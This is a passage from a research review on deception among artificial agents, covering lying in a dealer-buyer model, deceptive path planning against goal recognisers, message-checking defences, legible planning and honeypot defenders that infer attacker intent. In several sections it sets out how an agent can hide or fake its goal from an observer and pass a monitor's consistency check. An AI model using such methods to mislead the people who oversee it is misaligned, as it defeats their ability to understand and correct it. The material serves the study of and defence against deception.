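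Sarkadi and colleagues call this *unintended deception*. Donald gave up on lying, but Ivan still ended up with the false belief that Donald wanted him to have. Donald could not have foreseen this, because under the Trust Rule the Ivan in his simulation believes the truth when he hears it. By their own definition, which requires an intention to deceive, this isn't deception.

The same numbers lead to a different result if Donald is reckless. An estimate of 0.256 is just above his threshold of 0.25, so he lies, and a sceptical Ivan is right to believe the opposite of what he says. The table compares the published profiles with an Ivan who suspends judgement, an option Sarkadi and colleagues did not give him.

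| Donald | His answer | Credulous Ivan | Sceptical Ivan | Ivan who suspends judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | "It isn't safe" (true) | Believes it, correctly | Thinks the car is safe, wrongly | Stays undecided |
| Reckless | "It's safe" (false) | Believes it, wrongly | Thinks the car is unsafe, correctly | Stays undecided |

At this level of trust, scepticism is no better than credulity. Either way, Ivan is right about one Donald and wrong about the other, and he cannot tell which one he faces. A slightly lower confidence would also make the reckless Donald tell the truth. With a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.8, his estimate would fall to 0.24, and the sceptical Ivan would be wrong about both Donalds.

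### Reversing an answer and suspending judgement

Ivan treats a lack of trust in Donald's answer as evidence for the opposite answer. If a trust of 0.4 means that Donald's answer has a 40 percent chance of being true, the opposite answer is more likely, at 60 percent. But a sceptical Ivan also reverses an answer that he trusts at 0.7, and so picks the less likely option by his own estimate.

A better threshold would not be enough, because Donald's honesty depends on Ivan's trust. Skill and confidence can't exceed 1, so Donald's estimate of success can't exceed Ivan's trust. A cautious Donald lies only when his estimate is at least 0.75. Ivan's trust is then also at least 0.75, so even a sceptical Ivan believes the lie. Whenever Ivan distrusts a cautious Donald, Donald is telling the truth, so reversing his answer never protects Ivan from a lie and always gives him a false belief.

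Suspending judgement would avoid this. If Ivan disregarded the answer he distrusts, he still wouldn't know whether the car is safe, and he has no reason to buy it unless he believes it is. The model's programming language can represent ignorance, and it even allows Donald to reply that he doesn't know. Ivan believes the opposite of Donald's answer because Sarkadi and colleagues gave him the goal of ending his ignorance, which he can achieve this way as well as by believing the answer.

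If Ivan stayed undecided, he would also pass up safe cars that an honest dealer recommended. A deceiver who wanted him to ignore a true warning would only need to seem untrustworthy when giving it.

Ivan could do better than either policy if he considered what Donald wants. A dealer who hopes to sell a car has no obvious reason to call it unsafe when it is safe, so even a buyer who barely trusts him should believe the warning. This reasoning requires only DoM(0), since Ivan just has to attribute a desire to Donald. It would succeed against the Donald of this model, who doesn't foresee how Ivan handles distrusted answers. A Donald who mentalised more deeply could expect Ivan to believe whatever seems to go against the dealer's interest, and could criticise one car to sell him another.

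### What the model supports

Unlike the unsuspecting receiver in the ultimatum game, Ivan correctly suspects Donald of wanting to sell him an unsafe car. But he misjudges how Donald will act after taking that suspicion into account. So an agent can recognise malicious intent and still draw the wrong conclusion from what a malicious agent says.

The model also produces straightforward deception. In the published car sale, a reckless Donald faces a sceptical Ivan whose trust is 0.8. Donald estimates his success at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and says the car is safe. Ivan's trust is above his threshold, so he believes the lie and decides to buy. Ivan does not model Donald's reasons, and Donald exploits this.

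Sarkadi and colleagues' study doesn't show that greater depth would have kept the target from being deceived, because Ivan reasons in the same way throughout. They vary trust, skill, confidence and the agents' profiles, but they leave higher orders of theory of mind out of scope and name an interrogator that can simulate the deceiver as future work. Their results list what the rules imply for each combination of settings. They did not measure how often any combination arises.

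The gap in depth between the two agents is unclear. Donald's belief that Ivan would buy a safe car and Ivan's belief that Donald knows whether the car is safe are both beliefs about what another agent thinks of the world, which is DoM(0) in Alon and colleagues' numbering. Donald goes further only in estimating how much Ivan trusts him, which arguably counts as DoM(1). The more obvious difference is that Donald uses his model of Ivan to predict how Ivan will respond before he acts, while Ivan does nothing comparable with Donald.

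The paper therefore only indirectly supports the claim for which Wagner and colleagues cite it, that an agent fixed at a shallow depth may miss malicious intent. Alon and colleagues also cite it, among studies of how deeper agents exploit shallower ones. A direct test would keep Donald the same, vary Ivan's depth, and count how often Ivan ends up with a false belief at each depth.

### People who consider what the speaker gains

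People can use more than a general level of trust to judge whether someone is lying. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) studied how people use this other information in a marble game. The sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver can see the mix in the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or calls it a lie.

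If the sender scores for red marbles, an accepted report of 7 gives the sender 7 points and the receiver 3, whatever the true number. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, both score as if the receiver had accepted it, but the receiver also loses 5 points. Participants played 100 rounds, switching roles after each round, against a computer that the researchers presented as another person. They did not learn after each round whether they had judged correctly.

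The first experiment had 212 participants. Oey and colleagues varied the share of red marbles in the box and the colour that the sender scored for. From the pattern of rejections, they estimated which report receivers were most willing to accept:

| Red marbles in the box | Sender scores for red | Sender scores for blue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 4.59 | 7.05 |

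When half the marbles are red, the most likely draw has five red. Receivers were most willing to accept reports of fewer than five if the sender gained from red, and of more than five if the sender gained from blue. Their distrust depended on what the sender stood to gain, whereas Ivan would disbelieve a dealer's warning as readily as a dealer's praise. Receivers could also reject a report of 7 without committing themselves to any other number.

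Senders adjusted their lies to what receivers would find plausible. When they scored for red and had drawn five red marbles, their false reports averaged 4.80 in the 20 percent condition, 5.48 in the 50 percent condition and 6.33 in the 80 percent condition. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including accidental ones. A sender who expected receivers to make accusations at random would tell the biggest possible lie whatever was in the box.

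In a second experiment, with 258 participants, the receiver saw only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender saw all of them and knew which ones the receiver could see. The size of the lies depended much more on the mix the receiver saw (effect size 0.119) than on the true mix (0.003). An effect size of 1 would mean that the mix explained all of the variation. Senders also lied more often when the receiver saw mostly red marbles and so would find a high number believable.

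Oey and colleagues conclude that senders and receivers are both "at least level-2 reasoners". They count from a player who acts at random, so their level 2 corresponds roughly to DoM(1). The evidence is stronger for senders than for receivers. Participants aimed to win by as many points as possible, and under the payoffs above, a receiver with that aim should reject a report of *k* red marbles when

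probability of a lie > 5 / (5 + 2*k*)

This comes to 45 percent for a report of 3 and 26 percent for a report of 7. A receiver who thought every report was equally likely to be a lie would still have reason to reject high ones more often, because accepting them loses the receiver more. Oey and colleagues say that either the receiver's own preferences or an awareness of the sender's motives could produce this pattern. Even if receivers did consider motives, they only needed to expect people to exaggerate in their own favour, which is possible at DoM(0).

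It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond the game. The stakes were low, and switching roles every round may have prompted participants to take the other player's view. In earlier research, people detected lies with about 54 percent accuracy, close to chance, although much of that work studied cues such as facial expressions and pauses rather than what the speaker said. The marble game shows which reports people doubt but doesn't measure how many lies they catch.

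The most important difference from the ultimatum game, as Alon and colleagues point out, is that these players know the other side may deceive them. Because lying is part of the game, their models of the other side already include it, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game must first notice that something is wrong.

### Suspicion as a reason to think harder

An agent can also use distrust to decide when deeper reasoning is worth the effort. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, apply this idea to Avalon, a game in which two secretly "Evil" players try to sabotage three "Good" ones. One Good player, the Investigator, works out how the evidence would look if each other player were Good and if they were Evil, then assigns that player a level of suspicion. If it strongly suspects a player, and only then, it also asks what that player wants it to believe and why, which requires DoM(1).

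Saad and colleagues trained a small language model on written examples of this reasoning, and it detected the Evil players in new games better than the untrained version did. The training also taught the model to weigh evidence and compare hypotheses about each player, so the improvement doesn't show how much the deeper question contributed.

### Checking messages against actions

In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) propose a defence that replaces Ivan's fixed trust with trust that depends on how the sender behaves. Their agents share what they observe as they try to cover as much of a grid as possible. A self-interested agent on the same channel can learn to send messages that mislead the others.

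To check a message, the listener asks what it would do in the sender's place if the message were true. It then compares that action with what the sender actually does:

loss = value of the listener's own choice − value of the sender's action

The listener calculates both values for the situation the sender reported. If the loss is above a set threshold, the action doesn't fit the message, and the listener lowers its trust. Every agent starts fully trusted and loses or regains trust with new evidence. Listeners discard messages they don't trust. Unlike Ivan, they don't then believe the opposite, so when they suspect a message mistakenly, they lose information but don't form a false belief.

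Piazza and Behzadan tested the defence with three cooperative agents and one self-interested agent. With it, the team covered about as much of the grid as it did with an idealised filter that blocked unusual messages. The defence needs no extra training, but it needs a good model of how an honest sender would behave. They get this model by assuming that cooperative agents all follow the same policy or have access to each other's policies. Without that assumption, a listener could easily mistake an honest agent with different habits for a liar.

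Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi examine the wider limits of such defences in another 2023 paper. According to Alon and colleagues, it shows that deceivers thrive when their targets play in a fixed way, learn with a bias or act irrationally. It also assumes that the target can, within limits, use its theory of mind to tell deceptive from honest behaviour, which a shallow target may be unable to do. In *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Piazza (2026) writes that there is still no comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents, and sets out to build one.

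Comparing messages with actions catches a deceiver that says one thing and does another. It works in the grid task because the self-interested agent still tries to cover ground for itself, so its movements can reveal the deception. A deceiver willing to act in line with its false message for a while would pass the check.

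## How can an agent hide its goal from an observer who infers goals from actions?

An observer who cannot trust an agent's messages can watch its actions instead. Actions take time and effort, so they are harder to fake than words, but an agent can still choose them to mislead. *Goal recognition* means inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far, and many methods for it assume that the agent takes a fairly efficient route to its goal. An agent that knows this can act in a way that fits several goals equally well, or that fits a false goal better than the real one.

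### Inferring a goal from the cost of reaching it

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to recognise goals with an ordinary planning program, which takes a goal and finds a cheap sequence of actions that achieves it. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and runs the planner twice for each goal *G*. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O*, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. The observer then takes the difference:

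Δ(*G*, *O*) = cost of *G* with *O* − cost of *G* without *O*

If the difference is small or negative, the observed actions are a sensible way to reach *G*. The observer turns the difference into a probability and combines it with its prior belief in each goal:

P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β* Δ(*G*, *O*)))

P(*G* | *O*) ∝ P(*O* | *G*) · P(*G*)

The positive number *β* sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer efficient plans. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. After six steps, the shortest route to one goal has length 11.24 if it includes those steps and 8.07 if it doesn't, a difference of 3.17. For another goal, the difference is only 0.83. With equal priors and *β* set to 1, the observer considers the second goal more than seven times as likely as the first.

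Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including spelling words with blocks, delivering packages and breaking into computer servers. They generated plans for a hidden goal and showed the observer some of the actions. An observer that used an exact planner and saw at least half of the actions always ranked the true goal among the most likely. But none of the plans was designed to mislead the observer.

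The costs in the formula cover only what it takes to reach the goal, not what an observer might conclude from the actions or what the agent might gain from that conclusion. The method therefore assumes that the agent does not choose its actions to influence an observer. The observer's reasoning is shallow, at DoM(0), because it treats the agent as planning ahead towards a goal without modelling anyone's mind, including the observer's.

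An observer can allow for inefficiency and still make this assumption. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) models an observer with a parameter for how much inefficiency it expects. An observer that expects more inefficiency infers less from a detour, but it still attributes the detour to carelessness rather than deception.

### A detour on a grid

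The following grid example does not come from any of the papers. A walker starts at (5, 0) and moves one square at a time along rows and columns. Its real goal, A, is at (10, 10), and a decoy, B, is at (0, 10). Both are 15 steps from the start, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely to be the goal.

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, use a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's method that needs only the walker's current position. On the grid, it gives each goal the weight

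exp(−(distance left − distance from the start))

and a goal's probability is its share of the total weight. The table compares four routes to A.

| Route to A | Total steps | Belief in B after 2 steps | Belief in B after 10 steps | A becomes the likelier goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 15 | 2% | Under 0.01% | At step 1 |
| Up, then right | 15 | 50% | 50% | At step 11 |
| Two left, then up, then right | 19 | 98% | 98% | At step 15 |
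| Left, up to B, then right | 25 | 98% | Over 99.9% | At step 21 |

Going up first adds no steps, because it is one of the shortest routes to A. The observer's estimate that the walker is heading for A stays at 50 percent for 10 of the 15 steps, because each step up brings the walker equally close to both goals.

The route that begins with two steps to the left takes 19 steps instead of 15. The observer's belief that the goal is B rises to 98 percent and stays there throughout the climb. As the walker comes back along the top row, the observer favours B through step 13, considers the two goals equally likely at step 14, and favours A only after that.

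On the longest route, the walker reaches the decoy, B, and leaves again, but the observer still considers B the more likely goal for another four steps. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would recognise the deception as soon as the walker failed to stop at B.

A more tolerant observer would be less certain but still wrong. If it divided the difference in distances by four before calculating the weights, it would give B a probability of 73 percent during the climb with the two-step detour.

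### How far a deception can last

Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy escorting an important person to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy can hide the real destination or show a false one. On the grid, a walker can hide the real goal by going straight up or show a false goal by going left first. The detour is a masquerade, because it leads the observer to settle on a harmless explanation. The observer's uncertainty about the goal is 1 bit during the straight climb, the maximum for two goals, and only 0.13 bits during the climb after the detour.

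Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if, to the observer, some other goal is at least as likely as the real one. The *last deceptive point* is the last such step on a route. They judge this point by how far the agent still has to go, because an agent could circle a decoy and deceive indefinitely without getting closer to its real goal.

The layout of the goals limits how close an agent can get before its destination becomes clear. For one decoy, no step can be deceptive within the distance

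*r* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

of the real goal, where *a* is the distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the two goals. With several decoys, the smallest value of *r* applies. On the grid, *r* is (10 + 15 − 15) / 2 = 5 steps.

The straight climb and both detours reach this limit, so the detours don't bring the walker any closer to A before the observer's belief changes. The extra steps do make the observer wrong instead of undecided. That could justify the four extra steps if the observer has a single guard and sends it to whichever goal seems more likely, because the straight climb leaves the guard's destination to chance.

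Masters and Sardina compared four deceptive strategies with the ordinary shortest path on 50 route-finding problems from video-game maps, adding three decoys to each problem. They tested the routes at several points before they reached the real goal's radius, while deception was still possible.

| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% of the stretch | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
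| Shortest path to the real goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go straight to the best last deceptive point, then on | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but lean towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, but avoid every truthful step on the way | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Full deception made the path 15 percent longer than the shortest one when the planner avoided truthful steps, and 74 percent longer when it visited the decoy. Planning the route that avoided truthful steps took almost 7,000 times as long as planning the shortest path, mainly because the program calculated the observer's beliefs as it went. Masters and Sardina note that a planner could calculate those beliefs once for each map and reuse them.

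The shortest paths were also "deceptive" in 78 percent of cases near the start, although they involved no attempt to mislead. Several goals often lie in roughly the same direction, so an observer cannot treat early ambiguity as a sign that the agent is hiding its goal.

These results show how well the routes fool one particular software observer. Masters and Sardina did not test the routes on people, although *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) lists human-subject studies among the ways researchers evaluate such routes. Masters and Sardina also assume that the observer does not expect deception, which they consider reasonable for a first or only encounter. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler criticise existing methods for assuming that the deceiver can see everything and has a perfect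 model of its surroundings.

### What an observer infers if it expects deception

A walker who takes the detour thinks about what the observer will believe about its goal, which requires DoM(1). An observer can respond at DoM(2) by asking how an agent bound for A would walk if it knew someone was watching. Such an agent would want to look as if it were going to B, so the observer now treats two steps to the left as evidence for A.

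How strongly they count depends on how many deceivers the observer expects. Suppose that a deceiver starts out exactly as an ordinary walker bound for the other goal would, and that deceivers make up a share *w* of all walkers, whichever goal they have. After two steps to the left,

P(A) = (1 − *w*) × 0.018 + *w* × 0.982

| Share of deceivers expected | Belief in A after two steps left | Belief in A after two steps right | Belief in A while the walker goes straight up |
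|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 11% | 50% |
| 100% | 98% | 2% | 50% |

In Alon and colleagues' strict hierarchy, a DoM(2) observer models only DoM(1) walkers, so it would be in the bottom row. It sees through the detour, but it misreads an honest walker who heads right towards A with the same 98 percent confidence. This is over-mentalising, and it produces more errors than naivety does if most walkers are honest. Deeper reasoning helps only if the observer has a realistic idea of how common deceivers are.

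The last column is the same at every level of suspicion because walkers bound for A and for B can climb the middle of the grid in exactly the same way, and reasoning about their motives cannot tell them apart. Hiding the real goal can therefore work even on an observer that expects deception, whereas showing a false goal works only on one that does not.

The straight climb may still reveal that the walker is hiding its goal. Only one of the 3,003 shortest routes from the start to A begins with ten steps up. If ordinary walkers chose among these routes at random and one walker in a thousand always climbed straight up to hide its goal, an observer who saw the whole climb could be 75 percent sure that it was watching a hider. It would know no more about which goal the walker had. But people might well go straight up simply to avoid turning, which would make the climb weaker evidence of hiding.

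A walker heading to A could also anticipate the suspicious observer and double-bluff by stepping to the right. That requires DoM(3), and an observer could respond by adding another level of mentalising.

### Recognisers built for deceptive agents

Game theorists avoid this regress by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) does this for a game between an attacker who heads for one of two goals and a defender who has to guard both. Each time the attacker takes a step, the defender receives a unit of resources, or more if the step is longer, and assigns it permanently to one goal. The attacker wants the defender to assign as few resources as possible to its real goal.

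On a grid with steps of equal length, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to guard the goal with the higher prior probability whenever the attacker gets closer to that goal than ever before, and to guard the other goal otherwise. The defender can follow this strategy without working out at each step whether the attacker is bluffing.

The example grid shows why this works. Suppose the defender treats A as the goal to track. If the attacker makes the two-step detour to the left, the defender puts a unit on B for each of the first four steps. The attacker then starts making new progress towards A, and the defender guards A for the remaining 15 steps. Any route to A that avoids B ends with 15 units on A, so the detour gains the attacker nothing. A naive defender that guards whichever goal looks more likely, and chooses A in a tie, would put only 6 units on A.

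The equilibrium strategy protects one goal at the expense of the other. Rostobaya and colleagues used a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles, gave the goals prior probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and had the attacker play its equilibrium strategy. Under the equilibrium defender, the average for the less likely goal is 6, as calculated from their other figures.

| Attacker's real goal | Resources there with the naive defender | Resources there with the equilibrium defender |
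|---|---|---|
| The likelier goal (60%) | 8.33 | 15 |
| The less likely goal (40%) | 15 | 6 |
| Average over both | 11 | 11.4 |

The equilibrium defender's average advantage is small, and Rostobaya and colleagues found none in larger grids without obstacles. But this comparison favors the naive defender, because the attacker did not adapt its route to exploit that defender. An attacker that did could limit the naive defender to 11 or less, whereas the equilibrium defender is guaranteed at least 11.4 whatever the attacker does.

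Rostobaya and colleagues also tested attackers that used the two older forms of deception against the equilibrium defender. Keeping both goals plausible worked better than heading for the false one, but neither worked as well as the attacker's equilibrium strategy, which randomly mixes direct and deceptive routes. This fits the example grid, where heading for the false goal fails against a suspicious observer but keeping both goals plausible still works.

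The equilibrium does not correspond to any particular depth of mentalising. It requires both players to know the map, the two goals and the prior probabilities. The solution also relies on only one player having a secret. Rostobaya and colleagues note that this lets them avoid modelling beliefs about the other player's beliefs.

An observer can also learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an observer, a small neural network, on honest routes. It then watched a deceiver make 400 trips on the same map, with five possible goals. On each trip, the observer saw 40 to 60 percent of the route before guessing the goal. It then saw the full route and the real goal, and updated its model.

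Deceivers that relied on a fixed style of route worked well at first but lost their effect as the observer learned. A deceiver that adjusted its route after each trip also fell behind, because it was always responding to the observer's previous model. Cao and colleagues had the most success with a deceiver they designed to anticipate how the observer would learn. It kept the observer's belief in the real goal lowest throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. When they added pirates that chased the agent based on the observer's guesses, the pirates caught every kind of deceiver more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught this one least.

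The observer in these experiments could defeat a fixed disguise just by learning which routes led to which goals, without understanding why anyone would take a strange route. Such learning works less well when the deceiver adapts, as does adding a "disguised greedy" type in the ultimatum game. It also requires the observer to find out the agent's actual goal after every trip and to have many chances to use that knowledge, so it offers little protection against a deceiver that needs to succeed only once.

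According to Cao and colleagues, Masters, Kirley and Smith extended goal recognition in 2021 to examine how perception and memory affect an observer's susceptibility to deception.

### Making a goal easy to recognise

An agent can also use its understanding of the observer to make its goal clear, which is called *legible planning*. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue that this requires a second-order theory of mind, or DoM(1), because a robot has to consider what goal the observer will attribute to it. A deceiver has to consider this too, but it wants to keep the observer from recognising its goal.

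On the example grid, a cooperative walker bound for A would go right first. A naive observer would then be 98 percent sure of A after two steps, and the whole route would still take only 15. A walker who wants to hide its goal can go straight up and then right, which also takes 15 steps. An agent may therefore be able to hide its goal in as few steps as it would take to reveal it, and which it will choose cannot be predicted from its depth of mentalising.

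Persiani and Hellström illustrate legible planning with a robot that searches a building for survivors while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that are missing from the map. If the robot takes the most efficient route, the commander may misunderstand a turn it makes to avoid one of them. The robot therefore has to judge each route by how it would look on the commander's map, and it may cross difficult ground to make its destination clear.

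Their program finds a legible plan by generating up to 200 plans for the real goal and estimating what an observer would infer after each action. It then chooses the plan that makes the goal clearest on average, with an optional penalty for length. In tests on nine kinds of planning problem, the plans chosen without a penalty were on average 54 percent more legible than the most efficient ones, but about twice as long. A small penalty reduced the gain in legibility to 16 percent and the extra length to 36 percent.

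When the observer saw every action, the program could make block-stacking plans 2.4 times as legible, but only by making them more than six times as long, partly because it repeated actions that pointed to the goal. In the computer-intrusion problems, it found no plan more legible than the most efficient one. All these results come from a simulated observer, and Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work. They cite earlier research by Dragan and colleagues, in which people worked more fluently with a robot arm that moved legibly.

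Legible planning relies on the observer taking actions at face value. If the commander suspected the robot of deception, he or she could treat a clear move towards one room as evidence that the robot's goal was another, as the suspicious observer on the grid does. Persiani and Hellström also describe work by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati on agents that are watched by friends and enemies at once and need to inform their friends without helping their enemies.

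### When recognition fails for other reasons

An observer can misjudge a goal without being deceived, because it sees too few of the agent's actions. When Ramírez and Geffner gave an exact planner only a tenth of the actions, in the block-spelling problems an average of 6 of the 20 possible words tied for most likely. In a problem about moving keys around a grid, the true goal was among the most likely only 75 percent of the time.

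Limited computing time causes errors too. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found missed the true word in 27 percent of the block-spelling problems, even when the observer saw every action. The exact planner made no such mistakes, but needed about 2,100 seconds per problem, compared with 53 for the fast one. The observer reasoned at the same depth in both cases.

Some recognisers save time by discarding goals. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes a method that drops a goal if the agent strays too far from the best route to it. A deceiver could exploit this by taking a detour large enough to make the observer discard its real goal.

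The observer's list of possible goals may also leave out the true one. If a walker on the example grid wants to reach a shop at (3, 10) that the observer does not know about, it takes the shortest way, two steps left and ten steps up. The observer is then 98 percent sure that the walker is going to B. An observer who expects only deceivers would be 98 percent sure of A. Neither can be right because the shop is not among the goals they consider, even though the walker is not trying to deceive them.

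Errors can also come from the observer's assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, warn that predictions can become very unreliable if the observer doesn't know which past events influence the agent and cannot reconstruct them. An observer that assumes fixed behaviour may also fail to track changes in an agent that learns, whether or not the agent is trying to mislead it.

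More observations help show why an observer is wrong, because they usually help one that has seen too little but further mislead one that is watching a false trail. On the example grid, the naive observer gives B a probability of 88 percent after the first step to the left and 98 percent after the second. The walker bound for the shop misleads the observer in the same way until it stops at (3, 10), where the observer can see that it is at neither goal on the list.

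## Does modelling an attacker's beliefs help a defender recognise its intent?

The observer on the grid could see where the walker went, but an intruder in a computer system can often hide its steps. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, pointed out that earlier work on plan recognition assumed that the observer sees every action and that the agent does not resist being understood, neither of which is true of attackers.

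Geib and Goldman's program has a library of the steps that lead to each goal a hacker might have. To steal information, a hacker surveys the system, breaks in, gains full control, takes the data and removes the traces. Vandalising a website starts and ends in the same way. Because the steps have a fixed order, the program can infer some that it did not detect. If it detects a break-in and then finds that the system's logs are gone, the hacker must have surveyed the system first and deleted the logs. Nine sequences with up to three hidden actions fit these observations. One contains only the two necessary steps, four add a second survey, two add a step towards theft and two add a step towards vandalism. The program therefore assigns equal probability to theft and vandalism.

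Geib and Goldman's program helps against an attacker that hides its actions but not against one that fakes them. It assumes that every report is true, although Geib and Goldman note that an observer of hostile agents should question this. If a thief hid the theft and openly defaced a web page, the program would rate vandalism as the more likely goal. It reasons at DoM(0) and treats a hidden action as one that the sensors happened to miss.

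### A decoy computer that draws out evidence

A defender can also try to make the attacker reveal more about its intent. *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2021) describes a defender that does this on a *honeypot*, a closely monitored decoy computer that contains nothing valuable. The attacker is one of three types: a thief who wants to steal private data, a manipulator who wants to alter data that a business depends on, or a persistent intruder who wants lasting access with full control.

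The defender sees the attacker's actions only through an analysis of the computer's logs, in which one kind of search is easily mistaken for another. But the defender can plant or remove decoy files of either kind, add a weakness for the attacker to find, or misreport how much access the attacker has. It can tell without error when the attacker uses a decoy file.

In the I-POMDP numbering, the defender is at level 1, or DoM(0), and the attackers are at level 0, or DoM(−1). These attackers hold beliefs about the computer, so the defender has nested beliefs, such as how likely the attacker is to think the computer holds real data. Here the defender is both the deeper agent and the one that deceives.

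The defender starts with 100 candidate models of the attacker, each combining a type with a set of beliefs. After each observation, the defender uses the I-POMDP update to revise the probability of each candidate and the beliefs it contains.

In one simulated run, a manipulator thought that the computer might hold valuable data. Finding none would have corrected this belief, so the defender planted decoy files first. The manipulator could not tell them from real data and had thought decoys unlikely, so it became more confident that the data was real. In another run, the defender mistook a thief for a manipulator and planted the wrong files. When later observations did not fit a manipulator, the defender replaced the files before the thief noticed anything odd.

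Such mistakes harm the defender because the attackers assume a computer holds only one kind of valuable data. An attacker that finds both kinds starts to suspect decoys and leaves.

### How well the defender recognised intent

Shinde and colleagues compared this defender with two passive ones. One used no decoys, and the other set out every decoy and weakness at the start. Shinde (2020), in *Active Cyber Deception and Attacker Intent Recognition Using Factored Interactive POMDPs*, gives scores for 30 simulated runs and 30 runs on a real computer with a programmed attacker. The score is the cross-entropy at the final step:

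cross-entropy = −log(probability that the defender gives to the attacker's true type)

A perfect score is 0. With natural logarithms, a defender that considered all three types equally likely would score 1.10.

| Defender | Average steps, simulation | Average steps, real computer | Cross-entropy, simulation | Cross-entropy, real computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts its decoys | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0.153 | 0.068 |
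| No decoys | 4.30 | 4.44 | 0.649 | 0.410 |
| All decoys from the start | 3.26 | 3.86 | 0.451 | 0.256 |

If the logarithms are natural, the adaptive defender typically gave the true type a probability of about 86 percent in the simulation, compared with 64 percent for the defender with all decoys and 52 percent for the one with none. In both settings, the adaptive defender's lead over each of the others is more than twice its standard error. The 2021 paper gives slightly different average lengths for the simulated interactions (5.81, 4.42 and 2.93 steps).

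Shinde rewarded the defender only for keeping the attacker on the computer, not for deceiving it or identifying it correctly, so recognition was a by-product of a longer interaction. But length alone does not explain the recognition scores. The defender without decoys kept attackers longer than the defender with every decoy, yet recognised them less well because its only evidence was the noisy logs.

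### Depth or active probing?

The experiments do not show that modelling the attacker's beliefs accounts for the defenders' different results. The passive defenders also hold beliefs about the attacker's type, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that they mentalise less deeply. The one clear distinction is that the adaptive defender chooses its actions as the interaction unfolds.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice can achieve. A defender initially considers the three types of attacker equally likely. It twice sees a file search in the logs, which has a probability of 0.7 each time if the attacker is a thief or a manipulator and 0.3 if it is a persistent intruder. The defender now assigns a probability of 46 percent each to thief and manipulator, and seeing more file searches can't help it tell those two apart. It then plants private data, which a thief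 would take with probability 0.9 and the other types with probability 0.02. If the attacker takes the data, the defender can be 97 percent sure that it is a thief.

The calculation uses only what each type would do, so a defender could do it without modelling anyone's beliefs. Beliefs matter more for deciding which decoy to plant and when, since the attacker leaves once it becomes suspicious. Even for those decisions, a simpler model might be enough. Shinde draws each attacker's policy as a short flow chart. For example, the thief searches for data, seeks greater access if it finds none, searches again and then gives up. A defender that stored these charts as fixed patterns of behaviour could predict the same moves.

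Shinde and colleagues did not compare their defender with another adaptive defender that had the same decoys, logs and reward but did not model the attacker's beliefs, so they could not isolate the effect of modelling those beliefs.

They do mention a defender at level 2, or DoM(1), which believes the attacker sees a 10 percent chance of decoys. In that case, the attacker often left quickly. This doesn't isolate depth either, because the attacker's expectations changed along with the defender's level. An earlier version, *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020), describes the same result without mentioning a higher level. An attacker can suspect decoys, which are part of the computer, without thinking about the defender's mind. Mild suspicion may therefore be enough to make an attacker leave before the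 defender can collect the evidence it hoped for.

The tests also favoured the defender in a way that matters for the failure in the ultimatum game. Every attacker was one of the three types in the defender's model set and followed the policy the defender expected of that type. The attackers had no reason to disguise their goal, because they did not know anyone was trying to infer it. A manipulator that did know could take the private data first, and the defender in the calculation above would see this action correctly but be 97 percent sure the manipulator was a thief.

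Shinde acknowledges that real attackers may be less rational than the simulated ones, and leaves it to future work to model attackers that expect deception, using deeper nesting. Shinde and Doshi (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, later simulated attackers with human-like biases. The defender could exploit these biases to prolong the attack and so again gain more time to recognise the attacker's intent.

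### Money laundering and the cost of computation

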